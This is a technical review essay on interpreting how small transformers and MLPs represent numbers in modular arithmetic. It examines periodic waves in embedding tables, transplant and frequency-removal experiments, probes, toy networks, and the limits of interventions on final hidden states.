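In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, from scratch on questions that ask for the sum of two numbers up to 260. It reached 53.95% accuracy on new questions. They then trained it again from random weights, except for the token embeddings, which they took from the pretrained model and froze. Accuracy rose to 100% with all five random seeds, and training converged much faster.

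Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the periodic waves in the pretrained number embeddings. The experiment is consistent with this but does not isolate the waves, because they transplanted the whole table. The table also encodes the rough size of each number and contains vectors for the words in the questions. A stricter test would add a pretrained table with the waves removed and another with its number rows shuffled. GPT-2 also normally uses the same matrix as its readout. If they kept that design, the transplant supplied both the input embeddings and the readout weights.

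A model can get most sums right without the waves. GPT-2-XL, a larger model, reached 94.44% accuracy when trained from scratch, and its embedding table showed no sign of periodic waves. It approximated the answers and was often off by one.

In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) transplanted the parts of a network separately. The donor was a one-layer transformer that had learned a + b modulo 113, and the recipients had to learn 2a + b. Jia rescaled each transplanted part to the norm of the random weights it replaced, so a recipient without a transplant serves as a control with the same norm. A run succeeded once its validation accuracy had stayed at 90% or more for 21 consecutive checks, 50 steps apart. Failed runs count as 30,000 steps in the averages.

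| Parts taken from the donor | Successful runs of 12 | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27,950 |
| Attention and MLP | 0 | 30,000 |
| Table | 12 | 4,221 |
| Readout | 12 | 2,596 |
| Table and readout | 12 | 1,675 |
| Table, attention and MLP | 12 | 1,354 |
| Readout, attention and MLP | 12 | 1,158 |
| All | 12 | 1,058 |

The donor's table alone raised the number of successful runs from 2 of 12 to all 12. Its scale also mattered, since runs with the same table took 18,033 steps on average without the rescaling. The donor's attention and MLP weights were useless with a random table and readout, but worked well when either the donor's table or its readout was transferred with them. The layers are evidently adapted to the patterns in the table and the readout.

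The readout, however, was a better starting point than the table. A recipient given everything except the donor's table was only 100 steps slower than one given everything, so a one-layer network can apparently relearn a suitable table very quickly when the rest is in place. But in a two-layer network, leaving out the donor's table lowered average test accuracy over the first 5,000 steps by 89.5 percentage points. How much a transplanted table helps therefore depends on the rest of the network.

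### Tables with waves from the start

A researcher can also write the waves into the table before training, so that the table doesn't hold the other contents of a pretrained one. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, filled the table of a one-layer transformer with sines and cosines of selected frequencies and trained the model on addition modulo 113 for up to 50,000 epochs. They counted a run as successful when test accuracy passed 95%.

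With suitable waves in the embedding table, none of ten runs succeeded without weight decay, and eight of ten succeeded with it, after 28,550 epochs on average. With weight decay and an ordinary random table, two of ten succeeded, after an average of 44,100 epochs. Suitable waves in the table are therefore not sufficient, because the later layers still have to learn to use them, and in this set-up they did so only with weight decay.

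Eight successes against two is suggestive for such small groups (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.023). In a larger set of runs over five data splits, the baseline with a random table succeeded in 8 of 25, so two in ten is not unusually low for it.

Fast learning also doesn't require waves in the initial table. When Hampton and colleagues forced the network's internal vectors to unit length and scored answers by cosine similarity, all ten runs with a random table succeeded without weight decay, after an average of 1,240 epochs. Starting with waves reduced the average to 720. Five different random sets of five frequencies gave averages between 760 and 880. So one set of frequencies is about as good as another before training, and a band becomes indispensable only after the layers have adapted to it.

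The same configuration succeeded in all ten runs on multiplication but in only one of ten on subtraction, even though subtraction uses the same waves as addition. This contrast is hard to interpret because these tasks had no matched baselines, but it is a reason not to infer from quick learning that the initial waves fit the task.

### Why a visible spectrum is not enough

Computing the spectrum of an embedding table takes seconds and needs no edit. However, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tall peak at some frequency can be misleading evidence that the network uses that frequency.

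They trained language models of several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The tokenizer gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token, so every embedding table has 1,000 number rows in a known order. The tables of a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent design) and an LSTM (an older one) all had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A list of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no network, had peaks at the same periods.

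The researchers then trained linear probes to predict a number's last digit (its remainder modulo 10) from its row in the embedding table. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The probes scored 85 on the transformer, or about 87% of digits correct, and 78 on the Gated DeltaNet. They scored at chance on the LSTM and the list of counts, even though the LSTM's table had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

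The two measurements can disagree because a Fourier coefficient pools all 1,000 numbers, while a probe classifies each one separately. Suppose one column of a table contains a wave of period 10 with amplitude 0.2, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. The expected power at period 10 is about eleven times that at neighbouring frequencies, which makes a clear peak. But the wave accounts for only 2% of the column's variance, too little to identify a number's last digit from its entry.

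#### The theorem

Fu and colleagues prove a general version for N numbers sorted into T groups by their remainder modulo T. The total variance of the group averages, which is the trace of their covariance matrix S_B, is exactly Φ_T/N, where Φ_T is the table's total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on).

The theorem shows that power at the period is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder with a linear probe. If Φ_T is zero, all the group averages coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. But Φ_T can also be arbitrarily large while every linear probe stays arbitrarily close to chance.

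The first half holds for the probes that Fu and colleagues trained, but not for every linear rule. Their probes are logistic regressions, whose best weights are zero when the group averages coincide. But suppose the even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers all have the value 0. Both groups average zero, yet a rule that calls everything below −0.5 even gets five of the six right.

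For the second half, they construct a table with one column:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The last term counts how many whole times T fits into n. Φ_T depends only on A. If B is greater than (T − 1)A, the values e(n) lie along a line in order of n, so with T = 10 the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear probe for ten classes can cut the line into at most ten stretches and give each stretch one label. Every full run of ten numbers inside a stretch yields one correct answer, so for 1,000 numbers the accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%.

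This construction does not always produce a visible peak. With A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is n, a straight ramp whose spectrum is smooth around period 10. The theorem is about the amount of power, and the LSTM is the example with a real peak.

What decides whether a probe works is how large the spread between groups is, relative to the spread within them, along the best direction v:

max over v of (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

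For the LSTM, this ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Within its groups, the variance along the widest direction was 8,569 times that along the narrowest, and this variation swamped the periodic signal. With residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, the 8,569-fold difference fell to 1,048-fold and the last-digit probe's score rose from chance to 39.

#### From spectrum to use

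The peaks can come from word counts alone. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, which destroyed the connection between each number and its context. The transformer's table kept almost the same spectrum, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. These models also use their table as the readout, so the counts may have shaped it through the output, where the model has to predict how often each number occurs.

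The difference also affected later learning. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on the scrambled numbers, even though the two models had similar spectra.

Fu and colleagues name Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhou and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from spectra. The criticism is only partly fair to these two groups, since both also removed frequencies inside their networks and measured the damage. It does apply to anyone who relies only on the embedding table's spectrum.

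Spectra need their own controls. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) applied the same analysis to random word pieces, which have no numerical order, and found that they also favour a few Fourier components. Their energy was spread much more evenly than that of numbers, so the number spectra are still distinctive, but some concentration is not by itself evidence of numerical structure.

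A spectrum also cannot show whether the network needs the weaker frequencies. Five frequencies held almost all of the energy in the embedding table of Manir and Rupa's transformer, but only 74.7% and 75.6% in two MLPs they trained on the same task. The remaining quarter may be leftover noise or may help produce the answers. Removing all but those five frequencies and measuring accuracy would show which.

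Even if a probe can recover the last digit from the embedding table, that does not show that any later layer uses it. Testing this requires removing the period-10 waves.

### Waves in the wrong order

A spectrum can also fail to show a band that exists. The transformer in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, which multiplies modulo 113, has waves that run along the successive powers of 3 rather than in counting order. A number's position in the list of powers is its discrete logarithm. For example, 27 = 3³ and 81 = 3⁴ are at positions 3 and 4. Their product, 2,187, leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 113, and 40 is at position 7. Waves along this list suit the task because multiplying two numbers means adding their positions modulo 112.

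The trained transformer's embedding table appeared to have no structure in counting order. Its energy was spread almost evenly across frequencies, with a Gini coefficient of 0.071 (0 means perfectly even, and values near 1 mean that a few frequencies have almost all of it). In logarithmic order, the Gini coefficient was 0.579 and four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their energy at one frequency in logarithmic order, and none did in counting order. Earlier studies had found the even spectrum and concluded that multiplication requires all frequencies.

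A classical result on Gauss sums explains why the spectrum is so flat. A wave along the powers of 3 has exactly the same power at every nonzero frequency in counting order, provided that the table stores the wave's sine and cosine equally strongly and has a zero row for the number 0. Each of the 56 frequencies then has 1/56 of the wave's power.

This makes the wrong basis a serious problem for removal tests. Deleting any ten frequencies in counting order would remove 10/56 of every important wave. Deleting the "strongest" ten would therefore do about as much damage as deleting a random ten, and the matched control would suggest that the network depends on no particular band. In logarithmic order, deleting four frequencies could remove nearly everything that appears to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports spectra and neuron activity but no such removal, so the dependence on those four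 is still a prediction. The pattern is fairly robust. It appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven leading frequencies each, and in about 80% of the random seeds tried for 113.

Choosing the order is harder when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 143 (11 × 13), the multiples of 11 and 13 have no inverse, so no list of powers includes every nonzero number. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examines tables for the moduli 113, 143, 154 and 165 in a Fourier basis adapted to this structure. The strongest peaks changed position between random seeds but remained arranged in blocks.

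The same work also uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a table's rows vary most and doesn't require knowing how to order them. For every modulus, about ten directions accounted for 95% of the variance. A researcher who does not know the right order can remove or keep those directions instead of frequencies. This would show whether the layers depend on this small part of the table, but not which functions of the tokens it contains.

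## Why does it not show that the hidden state carries the features?

Suppose that removing a band of frequencies from the embedding table reduces a network to chance, while matched controls do little harm. It is tempting to conclude that the final hidden state contains the same band. The argument has two premises:

1. The trained layers need the band in the table to produce the right answers.
2. The table can affect the output only through the final hidden state.

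The experiment supports premise 1 directly, and premise 2 follows from the architecture, within limits. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in language models, the only state after the last layer that can affect the answer is the one at the last position of the prompt, and that it affects only the answer's first token. Later tokens also draw on vectors that the model stored at earlier positions. If the embedding and readout share weights, the embedding table can also affect the answer through the readout. A modular-addition network with a separate readout and a single answer token has neither complication, so we can grant both premises.

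Together, the two interventions show that the final hidden state depends on the band. If editing the table left every final state unchanged, the logits would not change either. But a state can depend on a band without containing it, because the layers in between can turn the waves into something else that still determines the answer.

"Containing the band" could mean containing the token waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), or waves of the same frequency in the sum. The argument fails under either meaning, and checking two small networks by hand is enough to prove it.

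### Two networks with the same table

Both networks add modulo 5 and have a table with two columns:

E(n) = (cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5))

The five rows are points on a circle, 72° apart. For p = 5, only frequencies 1 and 2 exist, and this table contains only frequency 1.

**Network A** multiplies the entries of the two rows and combines the products by the identities for adding angles. Its final hidden state is

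h = (cos(2π(a + b)/5), sin(2π(a + b)/5))

The readout's weights for candidate c are the two entries of E(c), so c scores cos(2π(a + b − c)/5). For a = 3 and b = 4, the rows are E(3) = (−0.809, −0.588) and E(4) = (0.309, −0.951). The first entry of h is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two steps round the circle and matches the remainder of 2 when 3 + 4 = 7 is divided by 5. Candidate 2 scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.309, and candidates 0 and 4 score −0.809.

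**Network B** is a lookup network with 25 hidden units, one for each pair (i, j). Each unit computes

ReLU(E(a)·E(i) + E(b)·E(j) − 1.5)

Here E(i) and E(j) are fixed weights of the unit, which editing the table does not change. The dot product E(a)·E(i) equals cos(2π(a − i)/5). It is 1 if the two numbers are the same, 0.309 if they are neighbours on the circle, and −0.809 otherwise. For a = 3 and b = 4, unit (3, 4) gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The units with the next highest values, such as (3, 3), get 1 + 0.309 − 1.5 = −0.191, which the ReLU sets to zero. The final hidden state is therefore a list of 25 numbers with 0.5 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The readout connects unit (i, j) to the answer i + j with a weight of 1, so the right answer scores 0.5 and all others score 0.

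Both networks get all 25 pairs right. Removing frequency 1 from the table turns every row into (0, 0). All the products in network A then become zero, and every unit in network B receives −1.5 and outputs zero. In both networks, all the logits are zero for every input, so the network always gives the same answer, which is right for five of the 25 pairs, or 20%. Keeping only frequency 1 leaves the table unchanged and accuracy at 100%, so the two networks give the same results under both removal and retention.

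Now take the wave of frequency 1 in the sum out of the final hidden states, with a filter across all 25 inputs. Network A's states consist of nothing else, so they become zero and accuracy falls to 20%. In network B, the filter subtracts 0.04 cos(2π(a + b − i − j)/5) from unit (i, j). Five units feed each answer, so the scores become

score(c) = 0.5 · [c = a + b] − 0.2 cos(2π(a + b − c)/5)

where the bracket is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The right answer now scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Candidates that are off by 1 score −0.06, and those off by 2 score 0.16. The right answer still wins for every pair.

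Stacked as rows, network B's 25 states form the identity matrix multiplied by 0.5, so filtering across inputs has exactly the same effect as removing the corresponding two directions from each state separately. Although a filter across inputs mixes the states of different pairs, that mixing therefore does not explain why network B survives.

The other reading is that the final hidden state contains the token waves themselves. Both networks need these waves in the embedding table, but removing them from the final state changes no scores. Network A's final state has none to remove. Network B's has some, and removing frequency 1 in a and in b changes all 25 units. But among the five units that feed one answer, i takes each value from 0 to 4 once, and so does j, so the changes add up to zero.

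| Accuracy | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency 1 removed from the table | 20% | 20% |
| Frequency 1 in the sum removed from the final states | 20% | 100% |
| Frequency 1 in a and in b removed from the final states | 100% | 100% |

If only a fraction α of the table's wave is removed, the two networks behave differently because of a threshold inside network B's matching unit, not because of what their final states contain. Network A's state is multiplied by (1 − α)², so the order of the scores stays the same until α reaches 1. Network B's matching unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it receives 2(1 − α) − 1.5 and stops firing at α = 0.25.

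### How much of a state follows the sum?

Network B's final state is not free of sum waves. To measure how much of a state's variation they account for, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan define a quantity they call the Fourier fraction. They stack the hidden states for all p² pairs as the rows of a matrix H and compute

A_H = ‖P H‖² / ‖C H‖²

C subtracts each column's mean, so the denominator is the centred energy, which is the total squared variation of the states across inputs. P projects onto the addition family, so each row becomes the average state for that sum minus the overall mean. A_H is 1 if all the variation depends only on the sum, and 0 if none of it does.

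A_H is 1 for network A. For network B, each of the 25 states has an energy of 0.25, for a total of 6.25. The mean state has 0.02 in each of its 25 entries, and subtracting it from every state reduces the total by 0.25, so the denominator is 6. For the numerator, five pairs share each sum, and each pair has its own unit, so the average state for a sum has 0.1 in five entries. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.08 in those five entries and −0.02 in the other twenty, with an energy of 0.04. Over 25 pairs this adds up to 1, so A_H is 1/6.

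The rest of network B's energy is in other families:

| Share of centred energy | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the sum | 1 | 1/6 |
| Patterns in a only | 0 | 1/6 |
| Patterns in b only | 0 | 1/6 |
| Patterns in the difference | 0 | 1/6 |
| Other interactions | 0 | 1/3 |

A lookup state of this kind spreads its energy evenly over all p² − 1 non-constant patterns, of which p − 1 are in the addition family. Its Fourier fraction is therefore 1/(p + 1), which is less than 1% for p = 113.

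What energy network B has in the addition family is split equally between frequencies 1 and 2. The network still gives the right answer without frequency 1 because frequency 2 in the sum is enough to identify it. Removing the whole family would reduce its accuracy to chance. Janati and colleagues point out, however, that even a lookup network scores perfectly when only the family is kept, because the filter averages over inputs with the same answer.

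Networks that generalise can also have a low Fourier fraction. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units to add modulo 31. The readout directly follows that layer, so the layer's activations are the final hidden state. Over a preset stretch of training, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90% in every run, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The fraction would be 1/32, or about 0.03, for a pure lookup state and is 0.4 for the ideal network they calculate. The trained networks answered most new pairs correctly even though about 88% of the variation in their final states lay outside the addition family.

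That figure does not mean the addition family was unimportant to them. The other variation may cancel in the readout, as it does in network B. The measure also gives more weight to neurons with large activations, and it can rise just because the other energy shrinks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan add that a high value does not guarantee correct predictions, so they also fitted a new readout to the states and tested it on held-out pairs.

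### Does accuracy on new pairs rescue the argument?

Network B has a unit for each of the 25 pairs, and someone had to write in every answer. A trained network that answers held-out pairs correctly therefore can't work like network B.

We cannot rule out every other change of form. Add a layer to network A with five units, one for each candidate c:

ReLU(cos(2π(a + b − c)/5) − 0.5)

Only the right answer's unit fires, at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.5 and stay at zero. This network computes the sum of any pair by the same rule as network A, without storing any pairs. But its final hidden state has 0.5 at the right answer and zeros elsewhere. If we remove frequency 1 in the sum, we get the same scores as network B after that edit: 0.3 for the right answer, −0.06 for candidates off by 1 and 0.16 for candidates off by 2, so accuracy stays at 100%.

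The Fourier fraction of this network is 1, because its state depends only on the sum. So a network that computes a rule with waves of frequency 1, and whose final state varies only with the sum, may not need that frequency in its final state. Here the ReLU has created a wave of frequency 2 that can replace it. The extra layer also makes the network sensitive to partial table edits, much like network B. Its firing unit turns off once a researcher has removed about 29% of the table's wave.

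### Would a simple network change the form of its input?

One could object that these examples are contrived. Weight decay favours solutions with small weights, so a network that has waves of frequency 35 in its table and could use them at its readout is unlikely to turn them into anything else. In a transformer, residual connections also preserve much of what the table supplied.

We can answer the objection for the token waves from the task alone. They have no component in the addition family, so any network that solves the task has to build new functions from them. Network A, which is about as simple as a solution can be, has no token waves in its final state.

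The narrower claim, that the frequency survives even though the function changes, is often true for transformers trained on modular addition. It held for five of the six strong frequencies in the embedding table of Nanda and colleagues' network, but they had to examine the MLP and the logits to find out which five. Simplicity is a good reason to look for the table's frequencies in the final state, but it doesn't establish that they are there.

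Residual connections do not show that the hidden state carries the features either, because they copy a vector whether or not anything later uses the copy. Nanda and colleagues' network kept its accuracy without the direct path around the MLP, so the token waves that path carried were present in the final state but not needed for correct answers.

There is also some evidence from language models that deep states no longer resemble the embedding table. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) studied a version of BERT (an older 12-layer model that reads text) fine-tuned to classify film reviews. After each layer, they looked for the rows of the table closest in direction to the hidden state at each word.

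In one review, the hidden state for the word "ashamed" was closest to the embedding table's row for "ashamed" up to layer 9. After layer 10, the row for a marker that separates passages was closest, and the row for "ashamed" was second. After layer 12, the five closest rows were those for the marker, "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". Conti and colleagues conclude that the states become harder to interpret in terms of the table from about layer 8.

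This observation comes from one sentence, and fine-tuning may have changed the last layers most. It also concerns only the form of the state, which may retain information about a word even when it no longer resembles the word's row in the embedding table. Conti and colleagues note that earlier work had recovered input tokens from hidden states with trained classifiers, although less reliably in deeper layers.

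### Features that arise after the table

A feature can also be missing from the embedding table but present in the final hidden state. The table in the toy networks has no frequency 2, yet network B's final state has as much of frequency 2 as of frequency 1. Any nonlinear step can create new frequencies in this way.

Networks without a learned table provide the same evidence. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, an MLP with 256 hidden neurons learns to add modulo 97 from one-hot inputs, in which each number has a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. Viewed as a table, these inputs form the identity matrix, which has equal energy at all 48 frequencies. After training, the neurons' input weights are close to periodic square waves, consistently across 15 random seeds. The first trained layer therefore selects a few frequencies that the table did not favour.

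Where the table ends is partly a matter of definition, however. Sager and colleagues treated such first-layer weights as the table, and on their definition the waves are in it. He and colleagues describe a network that can have either fixed one-hot vectors or a trainable embedding in front of its neurons. A neuron responds only to the product of the embedding E and its own weights θ, and for any invertible matrix M

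(E M)(M⁻¹ θ) = E θ

We can therefore move M from the weights into the table without changing any output. If E is invertible, choosing M = E⁻¹ turns the table into the identity matrix, which has a flat spectrum. Janati and colleagues note that a transformer without normalisation can similarly absorb an invertible change of basis in the vectors that pass between its layers.

This freedom to change basis may completely change the amount of energy at each frequency, but it does not change the result of the removal test. Removing a frequency from the columns of E M gives (I − P) E M, which the compensating M⁻¹ turns back into (I − P) E. The same is true of final hidden states, so the Fourier fraction also depends on the basis.

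#### Images instead of tokens

The networks in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* learn addition modulo 23 from pictures. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, and the network must generate the image of the right letter. An embedding layer that converts pixels into vectors replaces the lookup table.

In the simpler version of the task, each number always has the same image. The operand waves at the attention step have frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9, and by the entrance to the feed-forward layer their products have largely replaced them. Along the direction for the cosine of the sum at frequency 1, the activations follow

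138,910 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 139,849 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The two coefficients are almost equal, so this is very nearly a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). Across eight such directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the addition identities accounted for 87% to 96% of the variance.

The harder version has 256 different images for each letter. Principal component analysis showed the images of different letters mixed together in the output of the embedding layer. A network that passed this output straight to attention did not generalise, and making it wider did not help. When the researchers added a feed-forward layer before attention, that layer's output formed clearer clusters, one per letter, and the network reached 94% accuracy on new pairs. Here, even the identity of each number becomes clear only after the embedding.

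Although the comparison of architectures is an experiment, the evidence for where the features arise comes from observing spectra and plots. Nobody removed a feature to test whether the network depended on it. A plot of a few principal components can also miss structure that a probe would find.

#### A table that loses its peaks

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 long after it had generalised. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy had fallen to 60% at the late checkpoint whose frequencies they analysed.

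Frequencies 6, 16 and 49 were the strongest in the embedding table throughout. Their published values add up to 28% of the table's energy before the network generalised, 89% when test accuracy peaked, and 12% after the collapse. For each Δ, Prakash and Martin took the output logit of the candidate that is off by Δ from the right answer and averaged it over all pairs. As a function of Δ, this average had the same three leading frequencies at every stage. Its power at frequency 49 was about 48 times as great after the collapse as at peak test accuracy.

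These measurements are again only observational. They suggest, but do not establish, that the table lost its waves while the output kept them. In a flat spectrum, three of 56 frequencies would hold about 5% of the energy, so the table's 12% is still a visible excess, which later layers could amplify. Averaging over all pairs also discards everything in the logits that does not depend on Δ alone, which may be a great deal in a network that gets 40% of the test pairs wrong. The power may have grown only because the logits became larger overall.

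Prakash and Martin also write that the attention keys, the vectors that help set the attention weights, were tightly concentrated on these three frequencies after the collapse, but by their figures the frequencies held only about 14% of the keys' energy. The safest conclusion is that a table can lose most of its concentration on a few frequencies while those frequencies remain the strongest in the average output.

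### Matching a late change with an early one

A theorem by Ding and colleagues gives a more general reason not to infer a feature's location from where an edit works. They wanted to adapt a trained language model to a new task by adding vectors to its input embeddings, and asked whether changes at the input can achieve as much as changes deeper in the model. They can to first order, meaning for very small changes. Under one condition, each small change to a prompt's hidden states at some depth is produced by exactly one change at an earlier depth, which therefore has the same effect on the first token of the answer.

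The proof uses the Jacobian T, the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change δ in the earlier states into the resulting change Tδ in the later ones. A token's state can affect only its own position and those after it, so T is block triangular when the positions are listed in order. Each diagonal block describes how one token's earlier state affects its own later state. The proof assumes that all of these blocks are invertible, which makes T invertible, so the early change that produces a desired late change Δ is T⁻¹Δ.

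The theorem implies that if a small change to a hidden state alters the answer, a small change to the input vectors alters it in the same way, so finding either change does not show where the feature is. But the theorem covers changes chosen separately for every prompt and every position. An edit to the embedding table changes a token in the same way wherever it appears, so the theorem does not imply that such an edit can reproduce any edit to the final states.

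With p = 113 and vectors of length 128, changing the final state separately for each of the 12,769 pairs means choosing 1,634,432 numbers. The 113 number rows of the table have only 14,464 entries. To first order, editing these rows can therefore change the final states only within a subspace that has at most 1/113 of the dimensions of all possible changes.

Ding and colleagues faced the same restriction, because vectors fitted to one prompt do not carry over to the next, and vectors that serve every prompt have to be shared. In one model that reads images and text, they calculated the effect of sharing a single vector across all tokens. The last token of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer had 76% of the gradient, which measures how strongly small changes there affect the loss, but they would have received less than 2% of the update.

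Removing a band is also rarely a small change. In network A, removing a fraction α of the table's wave multiplies the final state by (1 − α)², which is close to 1 − 2α when α is small. At α = 1, that approximation gives a state of the original length pointing the opposite way, but the actual state is zero. The theorem also does not strictly apply to network A, because the network turns four input numbers into two and so has no inverse.

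Even where the theorem applies, the matching early change may not involve the numbers. Because T is triangular, an early change that affects the final hidden state only at "=" must be a change to the vector for "=", chosen separately for each pair. The rows for a and b, which contain the waves, do not change.

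## What does an intervention on the final hidden state prove?

Only the readout comes after the final hidden state, so no later layer can compensate for an edit there, which makes the results easy to interpret. If removing a band leaves accuracy intact, the readout does not need that band to answer the tested inputs correctly. If removing it makes accuracy collapse while matched controls do little harm, the readout depends on it.

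The test can show whether the readout needs the token waves, which an edit to the embedding table does not show. Janati and colleagues removed one family of patterns at a time from the final states of networks that add modulo 113, at 43 checkpoints where accuracy was at least 95%. Average accuracy was 99.85% without the patterns that depend only on a, such as cos(wa), and the same without those that depend only on b, so these readouts hardly need the token waves.

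Removing the addition family left an average accuracy of 1.71%, close to the chance level of 0.88%. This result is much less informative, because the final hidden state must determine the answer in any accurate network. If two pairs with different answers had the same final state, the network would give both the same answer and get at least one wrong. The final state must therefore contain patterns in the sum whether the network used the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a lookup, so finding them is little evidence of how or where the network computed the answer.

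### Retention as an average over the right answer

Keeping only the addition family gave 100% accuracy at all 43 checkpoints. Most of this result follows from what the filter does, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the family alone produces the correct answers.

The p pairs (a + t, b − t), where t runs from 0 to p − 1, all have the same sum. Moving from (a, b) to (a + t, b − t) changes the angle of a wave cos(2π(ka + lb)/p + φ) on the grid of pairs by 2π(k − l)t/p. If k = l, the angle stays the same for every t, so averaging the wave over these pairs leaves it unchanged. If k and l differ, the angles are evenly spaced around the circle and their cosines add up to zero. Averaging therefore keeps the waves with k = l, which are the addition family and the constant, and removes all the others. This is why retention replaces each state with m(a + b), the average over all pairs with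 the same sum.

A network that gets every pair right must pass this test, because the readout is linear and the logits of an averaged state are therefore the average of the logits. In each of the p pairs with sum s, the right answer scores higher than every other answer, so it also scores higher on average. Removal must cause some errors, because it leaves every sum with the same average logits. The right answer can have the highest average for at most one sum, so at most one of the p answers can keep all of its pairs right.

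One of toy networks A and B adds waves, and the other looks up stored answers. Both score 100% when only the addition family is left in their final states, and 20% when the whole family is removed. More generally, if a network's logits depend only on the sum, keeping only the addition family leaves them unchanged and removing it makes them constant, whatever method the network uses.

#### A lookup that becomes perfect

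Janati and colleagues built a control that only memorises its training examples. It gives the right answer a score of 1 on each of 3,830 training pairs and gives every answer a score of 0 on the other 8,939 pairs. Its accuracy on those held-out pairs is no better than chance, between 0.76% and 0.91% over five random splits.

After retention, the control gets all 8,939 held-out pairs right in every split. About 34 of the 113 pairs with a given sum are in the training set, so averaging gives the right answer a score of about 34/113 = 0.30, while every other answer stays at 0. The filter has copied the stored answers to the pairs that lacked them. The researchers also relabelled the answers at random, and the control was still perfect under the new labels, although the rule was no longer addition.

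After removal, the control still gets its training pairs right, which are 30% of all pairs, because each score of 1 falls only to about 0.7. It gets none of the held-out pairs right, because the right answer now has the lowest score. The trained networks got at most 4.24% of all pairs right after removal. This distinguishes them from the control, but their accuracy on held-out pairs before removal already did.

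The control matters most for claims about early training. A network that Janati and colleagues trained with the AdamW optimiser scored 95.14% after retention at step 3,000, when its ordinary accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.30%. The lookup control scores even higher without having learned anything about addition, so the network's score does not show that it already had a hidden ability to add.

Testing each state on its own avoids this problem. In five other networks, the researchers trained a fresh readout on the final states of the training pairs and tested it on the held-out pairs. It got at most 1.12% right while the networks were memorising, and at least 99.40% right after they had generalised. Unlike retention, this test separates memorisation from generalisation. A low score does not prove that the information is missing, though, since a nonlinear readout might still find it.

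Retaining only one family's component can also give much higher accuracy than the intact network. At one checkpoint of a four-layer network, the addition family alone gave 100% accuracy, while the intact network reached 45.85%. On average, the family gave the right answer a margin of 5.72 over its strongest rival, and the rest of the state reduced that margin by 6.43. Multiplying the family's component by 2.55 raised accuracy to at least 95%, and multiplying it by 6 raised it to 99.91%. The family alone was sufficient for the right answer, but in the intact network the rest of the state often outweighed it.

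### Do stricter tests identify the method?

A researcher can keep the energy in the addition family and change only its frequencies. The edited state still depends only on the sum, but it now carries one frequency where the readout is tuned to another.

Suppose we move network A's wave from frequency 1 to frequency 2. Its final state becomes the cosine and sine of 4π(a + b)/5, while the readout's weights for candidate c are still the cosine and sine of 2πc/5. The score for c is then cos(2π(2(a + b) − c)/5), so the network outputs twice the sum, modulo 5. For 3 + 4, it outputs 4 instead of 2. It is right only when a + b is divisible by 5, which is 20% of cases.

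In the trained networks of Janati and colleagues, the same kind of edit cut average accuracy to 2.64%, with individual trials ranging from 0.88% to 15.04%. The trained readouts therefore depend on particular frequencies, not just on the presence of some pattern in the sum.

This still does not show how the network computed the sum. The lookup control also falls to about 3% when its frequencies are swapped, and toy network B falls to 20% when its two are. Any readout with fixed weights depends on a particular arrangement of the frequencies, and the test detects that arrangement whether addition or memory produced the states.

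Janati and colleagues trained a network with the same initial weights and settings to compute a − b instead of a + b, and the result looks just as persuasive.

| Accuracy after editing the final states | Trained on a + b | Trained on a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Only patterns in the sum retained | 100.00% | 0.88% |
| Only patterns in the difference retained | 0.88% | 100.00% |
| Patterns in the sum removed | 1.51% | 99.68% |
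| Patterns in the difference removed | 97.51% | 2.54% |

The two families swap roles, but the averaging identity predicts most of this. For subtraction, pairs with the same difference share an answer, so keeping the patterns in the difference averages over pairs with the same right answer. The value of 0.88% is 1/113. If a network's score depends only on the difference, it gives the same answer to all 113 pairs that share a difference, and because those pairs have 113 different sums, that answer is the correct sum for only one of them. The table confirms which task each network learned, but its accuracy had already shown that.

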